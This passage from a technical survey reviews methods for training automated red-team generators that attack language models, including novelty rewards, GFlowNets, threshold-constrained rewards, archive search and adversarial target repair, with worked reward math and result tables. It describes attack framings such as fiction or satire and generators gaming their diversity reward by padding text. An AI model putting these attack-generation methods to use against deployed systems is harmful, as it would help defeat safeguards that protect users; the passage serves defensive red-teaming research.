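An entropy bonus depends only on the generator's current probabilities, so it stays the same if the generator keeps writing the same hundred attacks throughout training. A novelty reward shrinks with each repetition, so an attack that earned the highest total reward early in training may not do so later.

A small example shows how this works. Three families of attack earn classifier scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Two attacks from the same family have a similarity of 1, and two from different families have a similarity of 0.2. If a share $a_i$ of all earlier attacks came from family $i$, the next attack from that family earns

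$$R_i - \lambda\,(0.2 + 0.8\,a_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the novelty reward. Let the weight be 1, and let the generator have written only the 0.9 family so far. Another attack from that family earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while an attack from the 0.8 family earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training moves the generator to the 0.8 family. As that family fills the memory, its reward falls too. The rewards become equal, at 0.27, when the three families make up 54%, 42% and 4% of all attacks.

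An entropy bonus could produce a similar balance between the two best families, but only at a weight of about 0.38, and such a large bonus would also spread probability over failing attacks, which far outnumber successful ones. If there were 1,000 other kinds of attack, all equally likely at the start and all scoring 0, successful attacks would make up only 2.2% of the output at that weight. With the novelty reward at weight 1, a failing attack that the generator has never tried earns −0.2, less than the 0.27 that the successful families still earn, so training does not favour it.

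This advantage depends on the weight. Above 2.75 in the example, a new attack that fails gets a higher reward than a repeated attack that succeeds, so the generator starts to favor novelty over success. Hong and colleagues warn of this and say that the right weight may depend on the model and task, although they used the same weights throughout. They suggest replacing PPO with an algorithm that prioritizes the main reward over novelty.

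Average similarity over a long memory can also miss copied attacks. If the generator copies one of 1,000 unrelated earlier attacks word for word, the average rises only from 0.2 to 0.2008. The word-overlap reward catches such copies because BLEU compares a text with its closest matches.

Hong and colleagues also measured variety in a way that favours their method. They calculated it from successful attacks collected over all of training, so a generator that moved from one narrow family of attacks to the next would score well even if it wrote only one kind at any given time. Their two measures, word overlap and embedding similarity, are also the two quantities they rewarded.

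### Giving each attack its own goal

Beutel and colleagues' system gets variety from another source, the generator's instructions. Each goal comes with an example attack and its own yes-or-no check, and the generator receives one goal and its example at a time. The examples seldom work, but they cover many subjects, so reinforcement learning only has to make them effective.

The team rewarded the generator for staying close to the example so that it wouldn't drift back to the same attack. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attack and the example, passed through an S-shaped curve. A similarity of 0.65 gives a reward of 0.27, 0.75 gives 0.5, and 0.85 gives 0.73.

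With different goals, the generator could still use the same trick every time. In an illustration from the paper, two attacks target unrelated kinds of harm but both ask for a satirical newspaper column. The team therefore let the generator make several attempts at each goal in one conversation, five during training. After each attempt, the software reports whether it succeeded and asks for a new, different attack. From the second attempt on, the reward depends on how much the attack differs from the most similar earlier one:

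$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\, \cos\left(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t), \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the new attack and $p_t$ is an earlier one. Because the formula takes the maximum instead of an average, copying any single earlier attack reduces the reward to zero.

### Removing the subject from the comparison

The embedding $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is meant to represent how an attack asks, and leave out what it asks for. All attempts at one goal share a subject, so their ordinary embeddings are similar even when the approaches differ. To correct for this, Beutel and colleagues take the embeddings of the example attacks for all goals in the batch and find the directions that these span, the "goal subspace". A standard procedure, the QR decomposition, expresses those directions as the perpendicular columns of a matrix $Q$. Then

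$$P = Q\,(Q^{\top}Q)^{-1}Q^{\top}, \qquad \phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)\,P$$

Multiplying the embedding by $P$ gives its orthogonal projection onto the goal subspace. Subtracting this projection from the embedding leaves the part perpendicular to the subspace.

Suppose an embedding has four numbers, which stand for cake, bread, fiction and lists. A request for a cake recipe inside a story is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), and a request for a cake recipe as a list is (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.64. A request for a bread recipe inside a story is (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), and its similarity to the cake story request is 0.36. By this measure, changing the subject creates more variety than changing the approach. If the goals are cake and bread, removing the goal subspace sets the first two numbers to zero. The two cake requests then have a similarity of 0, and the two story requests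 have a similarity of 1.

Real embeddings mix goals with style. The example attacks have their own style, so removing their directions also removes some information about style. The more goals a batch contains, the more directions the procedure removes.

The final reward multiplies together the scores for success, closeness to the example (first attempt only), and difference from earlier attempts, along with a length penalty. Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying worked best because the generator can't make up for a low score on one part by doing well on another.

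Before multiplying, the software rescales the diversity reward relative to the rest of the batch. When the standard deviation in a batch is 0.1, an attack 0.1 above the batch average gets a factor of about 0.92 and one 0.1 below gets 0.08. If every attack in the batch repeats earlier ones to the same degree, each gets a factor of 0.5, and the diversity reward has no effect on which attacks the update favours.

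### Measured success and variety

Beutel and colleagues trained three versions of each method and tested each on 654 goals outside the training set, with ten attempts per goal. An attempt counted as successful if the moderation classifier raised a flag. They calculated diversity from the cosine similarity between attacks, and style diversity in the same way after removing the goal subspace. Higher scores on either diversity measure mean more variety.

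| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator with one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards from Hong and colleagues | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal check and closeness to the example | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for difference | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
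| Several attempts, rewarded for difference in style | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The untrained generator's diversity score of 0.24 is a better baseline than a perfect score of 1. Plain reinforcement learning kept 8% of that diversity, the curiosity rewards kept a third, and the full method kept 58%, or 72% for style.

The comparison with the curiosity rewards is less clear than the averages suggest. A spread of 0.42 around 0.69 means that the three versions had very different success rates. If the spread is a standard deviation, rates of 0.93, 0.93 and 0.21, for example, would give these figures. The method also started well but succeeded less often on later attempts.

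The test conditions may have put Hong and colleagues' method at a disadvantage. Beutel and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each generator always chose its most probable next word. A generator that had learned to vary its attacks by sampling could no longer do so, while one trained to make several attempts in a conversation could still respond to its earlier attacks. Beutel and colleagues also compared new attacks only with those from the last ten batches, whereas Hong and colleagues used the full history. A generator could therefore repeat an older attack and earn the full bonus again.

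Beutel and colleagues trained one generator for each combination of rewards to find out which parts of their method mattered. With the goal check alone, the generator was about as repetitive as with plain reinforcement learning. Rewarding closeness to the example produced much more variety. Most of the improvement in the first attempt therefore came from tying the generator to varied starting points, and rewarding attempts that differed from earlier ones added to it. The order of the effects is more reliable than their sizes, because each combination was run only once and results differed widely between runs elsewhere in the paper.

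Results for planted instructions support the same conclusion. The untrained generator had a diversity of 0.23, and all three trained methods had 0.20 or 0.21. Rewarding a different style on each attempt raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 but lowered the success rate from 42% to 35%. Those differences are within the variation between runs.

### How generators exploit the measure of variety

A novelty reward based on a sentence encoder adds a second learned objective alongside the classifier, and generators exploit the encoder's errors too. Beutel and colleagues noticed that adding arbitrary text to an attack was an easy way to raise the diversity reward. The extra text changes the embedding, so the reward rises even though the part of the attack that affects the target stays the same.

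Their length penalty counteracts this. It is zero up to a length of 100, grows until 200, and stays constant after that. Because the team gave length a lower priority than the other parts of the reward, the penalty can at most halve the reward. Padding still raises the reward if it more than doubles the rest of it. For instance, raising the diversity factor from 0.4 to 0.9 would give 0.45 after the full penalty, slightly more than the original 0.4.

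One of the paper's examples seems to show padding despite the penalty. The harmless goal is to make the target state the capital of Australia. On its first attempt, the generator trained for style diversity politely asks the target to begin its reply with the answer. On its tenth, it phrases almost the same request as a command and adds a meaningless exclamation. The embedding has changed, but a developer learns little from the tenth attempt beyond what the first showed.

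Attacks can also score high on diversity but look similar to a reader. The curiosity-trained attacks scored four times as high on diversity as those from plain reinforcement learning, yet Beutel and colleagues found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". They passed the check of the assigned goal only 1% of the time, so any variety they had did little to cover the list of goals.

Word overlap is no safer as the basis for a novelty reward. It barely changed as the attacks from Tava's generators became less varied, so the reward would have stayed almost constant. Attacks that are worded differently also aren't necessarily realistic. Hong and colleagues noticed that their generator sometimes wrote incomplete sentences, which Dolly tended to continue instead of treating as instructions. This is a real weakness of Dolly, but a narrower finding than a set of varied questions might suggest.

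Tava recommends tracking the distribution of attacks as well as the success rate. Once a trainer rewards a measure of variety, a rising score on that measure no longer shows that the attacks are becoming more varied. The developer needs a separate measure that is not part of the reward, just as a success rate needs a judge outside the reward. Beutel and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of rewarded measure matters. The generator rewarded for style diversity did better on style diversity, and the one rewarded for overall diversity did better on overall diversity, though the second difference is only 0.01 in the table.

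### Difference from a fixed set of attacks

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the NVIDIA team measured how varied the attacks were before adding any reward for variety. Reinforcement learning did not increase variety, and the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average than those of the best trained models. But among the trained models, the more successful ones also wrote more varied attacks, whereas in other experiments, variety had fallen as success rose.

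The attacks probably lost so little variety because much of it was already in the generator's instructions, as it was in the example attacks of Beutel and colleagues. Each instruction names a goal, a specific example of that goal and a way to disguise the request.

The team then added a diversity reward for attacks with a low average similarity to a set that the untrained model had written for the training instructions. In one configuration, where the generator trained for a single pass against a copy of its original model, the reward slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised success on new ones. Successful attacks also became more varied than those of the untrained model.

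When the team added the extra reward to the configuration that had worked best without it, training collapsed, and the generator hardly ever succeeded even on the training goals. The team calls such collapses inexplicable and says more tuning might prevent them, but it lacked the computing power to try.

The design of the reward suggests two possible causes. The comparison set never changes, so a generator could settle on one attack unlike the untrained model's and receive the same bonus every time it repeats that attack. The bonus also works against the usual KL penalty, because it rewards the generator for moving away from what the original model would write.

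The team added the bonus to the success reward with equal weight, so an attack could earn the bonus without succeeding. The reward for success is 1.0 in the paper's main text but 0.2 in the appendix on this experiment. If 0.2 is correct, reducing the average similarity by 0.2 would earn as much as a successful attack, and the generator might have found that easier. None of these explanations explains why the other configuration improved, and the two configurations differed in both the target and the length of training.

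The NVIDIA team expected the reward to make attacks more creative, but when they read the attacks from generators trained with it, they could not identify any new features.

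## Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

A novelty reward adds variety to an objective that would otherwise have a single best attack. Some researchers have instead changed the objective so that its ideal solution is already varied. They train the generator to write each attack with a probability proportional to that attack's reward. If one attack earns 0.9 and another 0.6, the ideal generator writes the first one and a half times as often as the second, and neither crowds out the other. In symbols,

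$$p(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is the reward, which must be positive, and $Z$ is the total reward of all possible attacks. Nobody can calculate $Z$ directly because there are far too many possible texts.

### Generative flow networks

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, in 2021 as a way to train a network to sample like this, with molecules as their main example. The network builds an object one piece at a time. Text is a simple case, because there is only one way to build a sentence token by token from left to right. A generator then samples in proportion to reward exactly when $Z\,p(x) = R(x)$ for every attack. This is the trajectory-balance condition, and training reduces the squared error in it:

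$$L(x) = \left(\log \frac{Z\, p(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

The constant $Z$ becomes one more number to learn along with the generator's weights.

Suppose there are only three possible attacks, and the generator has already narrowed to the first:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Current share of the output | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Ideal share, with $Z = 1.6$ | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% |
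| Loss | 0.22 | 4.06 | 0.05 |

Training on this loss lowers A's share and raises B's, while training for the highest average reward would push A towards 100%. The variety lowers the average reward, since the ideal mix earns 0.74 and a generator that always wrote A would earn 0.9.

The loss can still fail to reveal a collapse if the generator learns only from its own attacks. Suppose it writes A 99.8% of the time and the other two attacks 0.1% each, and the learned $Z$ has drifted to 0.9. The loss on A is then almost zero, so nearly every batch looks balanced. The loss on B is 42, but the generator writes B only once in a thousand attacks.

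Trainers therefore store past attacks in a replay buffer and mix some into each batch. This works because the trajectory-balance loss applies to any attack, whichever version of the generator produced it. One stored copy of B is enough to produce a large correction.

### The first GFlowNet for red teaming

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, brought this method to red teaming. Their reward was

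$$R(x) = p_0(x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_y\left[\log r(x,y)\right]\right)$$

where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is toxic and $p_0$ is the reference model's probability of writing the attack. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, which amounts to raising the score to the tenth power. An attack whose replies all score 0.9 therefore gets 357 times the weight of an equally natural one whose replies score 0.5. Beyond that the reward levels off, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by only 2.6. The same step multiplied an attack's weight by 215 under the weakest penalty that Perez and colleagues used.

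The generator was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which the team had first fine-tuned on 3,003 toxic prompts from public datasets. About half of each training batch came from the replay buffer and the rest from the current generator, often at a randomly chosen sampling temperature.

The team then ran a second stage that took less compute. They collected the first-stage attacks that scored above 0.7 and had a high enough likelihood under the reference model, then trained the starting model to imitate them, giving every attack equal weight. The final generator therefore comes closer to giving each collected attack an equal chance, instead of sampling in proportion to reward.

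The table gives the share of attacks that drew a reply Meta's Llama Guard classified as toxic. The attack generators were trained against a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma.

| Method | Gemma 2B, the training target | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with five examples | 18.3% | 7.7% to 27.3% |
| Policy gradient with a KL penalty | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% |
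| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

The policy-gradient generator wrote nearly identical attacks, so on another model they either worked or failed completely. The full method's attacks worked at least some of the time on every model. But the first stage alone did worse on Gemma than prompting with five examples, so the high success rate depended on the second, imitation stage. Lee and colleagues suggest that successes against safety-trained targets are too rare to guide the first stage well. They also found that the first stage's results were very sensitive to $\beta$, and the second stage's much less so.

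The first stage still matters as a way to collect attacks. Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2, it gathered 9,021 attacks good enough to imitate, and the final generator succeeded 62.7% of the time. A replacement first stage that used novelty rewards gathered none. The replacement also changed the penalty and the source of the training attacks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sampling in proportion to reward. But it adds to the doubts about the 196 successes that Hong and colleagues reported against the same target with another classifier.

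Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-stage method with newer models in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. Their generator had 1.7 billion parameters and attacked a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Its attacks succeeded 8% of the time after the initial fine-tuning and 79% after both stages, while the average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. They did not report results after the first stage alone. They tested attacks in Turkish and English. With Llama Guard as the classifier instead of Qwen3Guard, Turkish attacks succeeded more often and varied less, while English attacks succeeded less often and varied more.

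### Removing the learned constant

The learned $Z$ is a weak point, because every attack's error depends on it and it starts as a guess. Stable-GFlowNet, the method of Kwon and colleagues, removes it by comparing attacks in pairs. Write $f(x) = \log p(x) - \log R(x)$. In a perfectly balanced generator, $f$ equals $-\log Z$ for every attack, so any two attacks have the same $f$. The loss for a pair is

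$$L(x_1, x_2) = \left(f(x_1) - f(x_2)\right)^2$$

and $Z$ has cancelled. In the three-attack example, $f$ is 0 for A and −2.48 for B, so the pair has a loss of 6.2, and training raises B relative to A without any estimate of the total.

The new loss comes with two filters. One skips pairs whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold, since a small difference may only reflect chance in the target's reply. The other filters out unnatural text. Kwon and colleagues gave an attack no reward if the average probability of its seven least likely tokens fell below a floor. Lee and colleagues had instead multiplied the reward by the reference model's probability, which ties the generator closely to what that model would write.

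The team counted unique attacks by grouping similar successes among 1,024 attempts. The treatment of unnatural text mattered at least as much as the loss:

| Reward | Learned $Z$ | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score times reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Score, with a floor on the whole text's probability | 65 | 78 |
| Score, with a floor on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

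The zeros in the first row point to a weakness of proportional sampling itself. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, almost all of them gibberish. Classifiers score these strings at only 0.2 to 0.3, but their combined reward is so large that an ideal proportional sampler would write almost nothing else. An ideal maximiser would instead choose an attack that scores 0.9. A proportional sampler therefore needs some rule that keeps its text natural, even if the classifier never gives gibberish a high score.

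The evidence for the paired form is weaker than it looks in the table. Kwon and colleagues also tried replacing $Z$ with the batch average of $f$, which gave 106 unique attacks and a 91.4% success rate, compared with 108 and 82.9% for pairs. Averaged over all pairs in a batch, the paired loss is exactly twice the loss with the batch average, so the two should train almost identically. The 8.5-point gap in success rate is therefore probably chance. Skipping the noisy pairs gave 121 unique attacks and a 92.2% success rate, which is 9.3 points higher than with all pairs. That gain is about the size of the gap that is probably chance. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that pairs alone do no better than the simpler alternatives, and argue that pairs are useful because they make it possible to filter out the noisy ones.

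The larger comparison is more convincing. Over three runs against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method averaged 134 unique attacks with a 92.6% success rate, compared with 18 at 93.8% for training with a learned $Z$ and a replay buffer, and 3 at 91.7% for PPO. Self-BLEU was 0.64 for the full method and 0.98 for the learned-$Z$ generator, which is close to repeating one sentence. The proportional objective alone therefore did not prevent the generator from narrowing to a small set of attacks.

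The full method's attacks also carried over to Google's ShieldGemma, a classifier not used in training, with a 93.6% success rate. They carried over less well to new targets, with about 15% succeeding against a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### The same ideal solution as a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also has a spread-out ideal solution, which multiplies the reference probability by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$. If a trainer gives a GFlowNet exactly that product as its reward, $R(x) = p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, the two ideal generators are identical. The objectives match as well:

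$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log R(x) - \log p(x)\right] = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)\right)$$

The left side is largest when $p$ is proportional to $R$, and the right side is the penalised reward divided by a constant.

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2021 work with connecting GFlowNets to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a reward for randomness, in cases like text where each object has one construction path. The 2023 paper extends the connection to objects with many paths. *SkillFlow* (2026), a work on coordinating AI agents, gives a version with an adjustable sharpness $b$, in which sampling in proportion to $R^b$ exactly maximises the average of $\log R$, plus $1/b$ times the entropy.

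Even the updates can coincide. Kwon and colleagues show that when both attacks in a pair come from the current generator, the average gradient of the paired loss is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\left(f(x) - \bar f\right)\right]$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$. With the reward above, $f$ is $\log(p/p_0) - r/\beta$, which is the penalised reward with its sign reversed and divided by $\beta$. Reducing the loss therefore moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE with a KL penalty and an average subtracted. The name of the method makes no difference at this point.

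In practice, the methods differ in the procedure around the objective, including the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues gave theirs a weight of 0.001, at which the ideal solution is itself narrow unless an entropy bonus widens it. Lee and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.1 allows a much broader solution, though their reward uses the logarithm of the score, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

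It also matters where the training attacks come from. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, point out that on-policy training minimises the reverse KL divergence from the ideal distribution. This divergence is an average over the generator's own attacks, so it rises only a little when the generator leaves out a kind of attack. Suppose the ideal generator would write half its attacks as stories and half as translation requests. A generator that writes only the stories, in the right proportions, has a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that lowers the penalised objective by 0.07, on a scale where an attack that is sure to succeed earns 1. Once translation requests become rare, whole batches contain none, so no update can bring them back.

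Replay changes this, because a stored translation request produces a large trajectory-balance error even if the generator no longer writes such requests. Bartoldson and colleagues built a system in which several machines fill a shared buffer while another trains from it. They warn that replaying only high-reward examples can cause collapse, so they alternate between recent attacks and a mix of high- and low-reward ones. They also estimated $Z$ from each batch. Kwon and colleagues removed $Z$ a year later.

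It is still unclear how much replay contributes. Kwon's learned-$Z$ baseline collapsed even though it had a replay buffer. Outside language, Tiapkin and colleagues found that ordinary entropy-regularised algorithms could match or beat established GFlowNet training. A clean test would train red-team generators with the same reward and penalty and vary only whether they learn from stored attacks, which none of these comparisons does.

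### Harmfulness as a threshold

Another way to make room for variety is to stop asking for more harm once there is enough of it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, argue that a red team has little reason to prefer a reply that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, particularly when the score is only a classifier's confidence. They maximise variety subject to the condition that the average classifier score reaches a chosen threshold. The condition enters the reward through an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

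$$\text{variety reward} + \lambda\,(\text{classifier score} - \text{threshold})$$

The software raises $\lambda$ when the average score is below the threshold and lowers $\lambda$ when the average is above. It applies the same kind of limit to gibberish.

The condition applies to the average score, so individual attacks are treated unequally, contrary to what the argument suggests. At any moment, a reply that scores 0.96 earns more than one that scores 0.83, as it would under the novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues. The method mainly automates the choice of weight.

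Zhao and colleagues also changed the novelty reward to compare each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours, instead of averaging similarity over all earlier attacks, which can miss copies. With this change, a repeated attack soon has its own copies as neighbours.

They tested both changes on a small GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions, tuning the fixed-weight method to reach similar success rates. Higher numbers mean more variety:

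| Method | Success | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Novelty rewards, fixed weight | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Novelty rewards, lower weight | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Novelty rewards, lowest weight | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
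| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The success rate follows the threshold closely, so a team can use the threshold to set the balance it wants. The gain in variety of wording is large at the highest success rate and small below it. The gain in variety of meaning is modest throughout, and at the highest success rate it is within the variation between runs. Some of the gain comes from the nearest neighbours, since adding them to the fixed-weight method raised its variety of meaning from 0.36 to 0.39 at a similar success rate. Automatic weighting helped more against the chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Llama 3, where success fell sharply with the fixed weight.

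Requiring less certainty from the classifier should also reduce the incentive to exploit it. Zhao and colleagues tested this by scoring the attacks with a second classifier. Plain reinforcement learning lost much of its success under the new scores, and DiveR-CT kept more of its success than the fixed-weight method at each level. The result agrees with their argument, but the second classifier was built to detect Danish hate speech and the attacks were in English, so its scores are a poor guide to which successes were real.

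### Archives and separate stages

Quality-diversity search produces varied attacks without training a generator to be varied. The best-known example for red teaming, *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), keeps an archive of attacks in a grid, with topics along one axis and attack styles along the other. A fixed language model rewrites an attack from the archive to fit a chosen cell, and the new version replaces the attack already there if a judge model prefers it. A successful story-based attack can't displace a translation request, because they occupy different cells and no weights change.

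People have to design the grid, though, and the search can't go outside it. Zhao and colleagues add that the search needs carefully written instructions for the rewriting and judging models and a starting set of human attacks. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, this kind of search found 33 unique attacks. They report its success rate as 66% in one place but list 38 successes in 1,024 attempts, under 4%, in another, so the comparison of success rates is unreliable.

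Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, split the work in time instead. Their generator first trains only for novelty and uses another model to paraphrase its best attacks. A second stage rewards it for toxic replies, with a KL penalty that weakens as training goes on. They choose which version to keep by the harmonic mean of variety $D$ and toxicity $T$:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{2DT}{D+T}$$

The harmonic mean gives zero to a generator with perfect variety and no success, while an ordinary average would give it 0.5. In the final comparison, where $D$ is one minus self-BLEU, ToxiPrompt scored 0.78, with a self-BLEU of 0.03 and an average toxicity of 0.65. A two-stage GFlowNet scored 0.57, with a self-BLEU of 0.43 and an average toxicity of 0.57.

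The harmonic mean combines average success and average variety over all the attacks, but the varied attacks need not be the successful ones. If half the output were one repeated attack that always succeeded and the other half were varied failures, both averages and their harmonic mean could be near 0.5, even though the generator had found only one weakness. Counting distinct successes, as Kwon and colleagues do, avoids this. The measure of variety also covers only wording, which favours a method that paraphrases.

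### What happens to the classifier's errors

A proportional sampler is as likely to produce a false positive as a real failure with the same reward. Lee and colleagues saw this when they trained against LLaMA 2 with a hate-speech classifier in place of Llama Guard. They print four attacks that ask for help with harming or glorifying some group. The target refused all four, but the hate-speech classifier scored the exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them between 0.00 and 0.02. The refusals repeat the violent wording of the requests, which may have raised the hate-speech scores.

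Imitating the best attacks doesn't remove such errors, because the same classifier's scores determine which attacks pass the 0.7 cut-off. The second stage then gives false successes the same weight as real ones.

If its reward includes the reference probability, proportional sampling keeps equally scored false and real successes in their original proportions, as the ideal generator under a KL penalty does, so it doesn't make a bad ratio worse. Without the reference probability, the ratio depends on how many fluent wordings each kind of success has, because each wording counts as a separate attack.

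Harms that the classifier underrates nearly vanish from the sampled attacks. Lee and colleagues raise the classifier's score to the tenth power, so an attack that draws a truly harmful reply scored at 0.3 gets about 1/59,000 of the weight of an equally natural attack whose reply is scored at 0.9.

Spreading the generator's output over many kinds of attack makes false successes easier to find. If one kind makes up 5% of the output, a reviewer who reads 100 random attacks has a 99% chance of seeing at least one example. If the generator has collapsed onto a single attack, the reviewer sees only that attack. Lee and colleagues adapted a generator to new targets by rescoring its stored attacks and repeating only the two-hour imitation stage. A developer who finds false successes could do the same with a better classifier or human labels, although the store would still contain only attacks that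 the original reward had led the generator to try.

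## Training against a target or classifier that is updated

A generator trained against a fixed target can keep earning full reward from the first weakness it finds. Novelty rewards and proportional sampling change the reward so that repeated attacks earn less. Another approach keeps the reward unchanged and updates the target to refuse the attacks that used to work. Those attacks then score close to zero, and the generator has to find different ones.

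The earlier calculation with attack families A and B shows why the timing of a repair matters. The untrained generator wrote A 2% of the time and B 1% of the time, and both always succeeded. Suppose training stops when 99% of attacks succeed, and the developer then teaches the target to refuse A. B makes up 1.9% of the output, about twice its starting share, so the generator can move to B quickly. If training had continued to a success rate of 99.99%, B's share would have fallen to 0.2%. A group of 16 attacks would then include at least one B attack about 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained generator. In that case, starting again with a fresh generator is faster than waiting for the old one to recover.

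### Repairing the target in rounds

Active Attacks, a method by Yun and colleagues, periodically updates the target and restarts the generator. The generator, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trains for 5,000 steps with a GFlowNet objective, and Llama Guard supplies the reward. Every 1,000 steps, the target is instructed to write a refusal to each successful attack collected so far, then trained for 200 steps to give those refusals without the instruction. The generator then returns to its starting weights with an empty replay buffer. A separate store keeps the successful attacks from every round, and at the end a generator learns to imitate all of them.

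The variety therefore comes from pooling the output of several generators, each trained against a different version of the target. Variety rose from round to round and levelled off after about five. The repairs added 1 hour 18 minutes to a 22.5-hour training run.

To compare methods, the team trained a copy of the target to refuse 1,024 attacks from one method and then attacked it with the others. The table gives average success rates over four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

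| Attacks used to repair the target | Attacks from the same method | GFlowNet, fixed target | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Novelty rewards | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet, fixed target | 2.1% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Every repaired target resisted the kind of attack it had been trained on, whichever method generated those attacks. The methods differed only when the repaired targets faced attacks from other methods. Active Attacks was somewhat less successful against the original targets, but its attacks covered nearly all of those the other methods found. The other methods' attacks did not come close to covering those found by Active Attacks.

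For the smallest target, the paper reports cross-success rates of 31.28% and 0.07% and presents them as a gain of more than 400 times. That ratio is unreliable because 0.07% is only about two attacks out of 3,072, if each of the three runs tested 1,024 attacks, and the 31.28% has a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points across the runs. The averages in the table are better evidence.

Yun and colleagues also found that embedding distances can be high when all the attacks concern one kind of harm, so they measured variety by category. Llama Guard assigns each attack to one of 11 kinds of harm or to "not harmful", and two attacks are at distance 1 if their categories differ and 0 if they match. For a large sample, the average distance is

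$$D = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the share of attacks in category $c$. This is the chance that two random attacks belong to different categories. A generator that divides its attacks equally among six categories scores 0.83, and one that stays in a single category scores 0. In the printed examples for the smallest target, three earlier methods each stayed in one category, while Active Attacks reached six.

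Some of that spread may come from classifier errors. In one published example of a successful attack, the prompt asks for the standard treatment for tetanus and the target gives a sensible medical answer, which Llama Guard labels as harmful specialised advice. In another, the prompt asks how to get a senator's phone number, and the target points to her official website. Such mistakes make up a larger share of the successes as the target gets safer, and each repair then trains the target to refuse those harmless questions too. Six tests of general ability, including school science and arithmetic, showed no clear loss after the repairs, but none measures whether a model refuses harmless requests.

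All the test attacks on the final repaired target came from generators trained against the original target or intermediate versions, not against the final target itself. The levelling-off after five rounds could mean that few weaknesses remained, or only that a small generator writing attacks of at most 20 tokens could find no more.

### Alternating updates with GRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues' AdvGRPO first trains the generator alone, then alternates between training the generator and the target, now called the defender, ten steps at a time for up to 500 steps. Half of the defender's training uses harmful goals, where its reward is one minus the generator's score for the reply. The other half uses harmless requests, where the defender is rewarded for helpfulness, so it can't maximize its reward by refusing everything.

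The generator needs its head start because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. When both sides began from scratch, the defender dominated and learned less. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a public collection, succeeded against the defender 32.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points between runs, compared with 21.8% when the generator had a head start.

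The best attack results come from generators trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. A 14-billion-parameter generator that could send several messages and received a separate score for each reply succeeded on 90% of goals from AdvBench and 91% from HarmBench, up from about 60% before training. Against three models it had not trained on, it succeeded 82% to 93% of the time. Models that had their refusals removed but were not trained to attack reached 55% at most, so willingness to write attacks is not enough to achieve the higher rates.

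These generators narrowed onto requests framed as thrillers or crime novels. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that act on the choice of tokens. One adds a bonus for entropy over the first five tokens of an attack, where its framing takes shape, whenever average entropy falls below a set level. The other rescales the update so that the tokens pushing entropy up balance those pushing it down. After 200 steps of training, they compared eight attacks per goal:

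| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Balanced updates |
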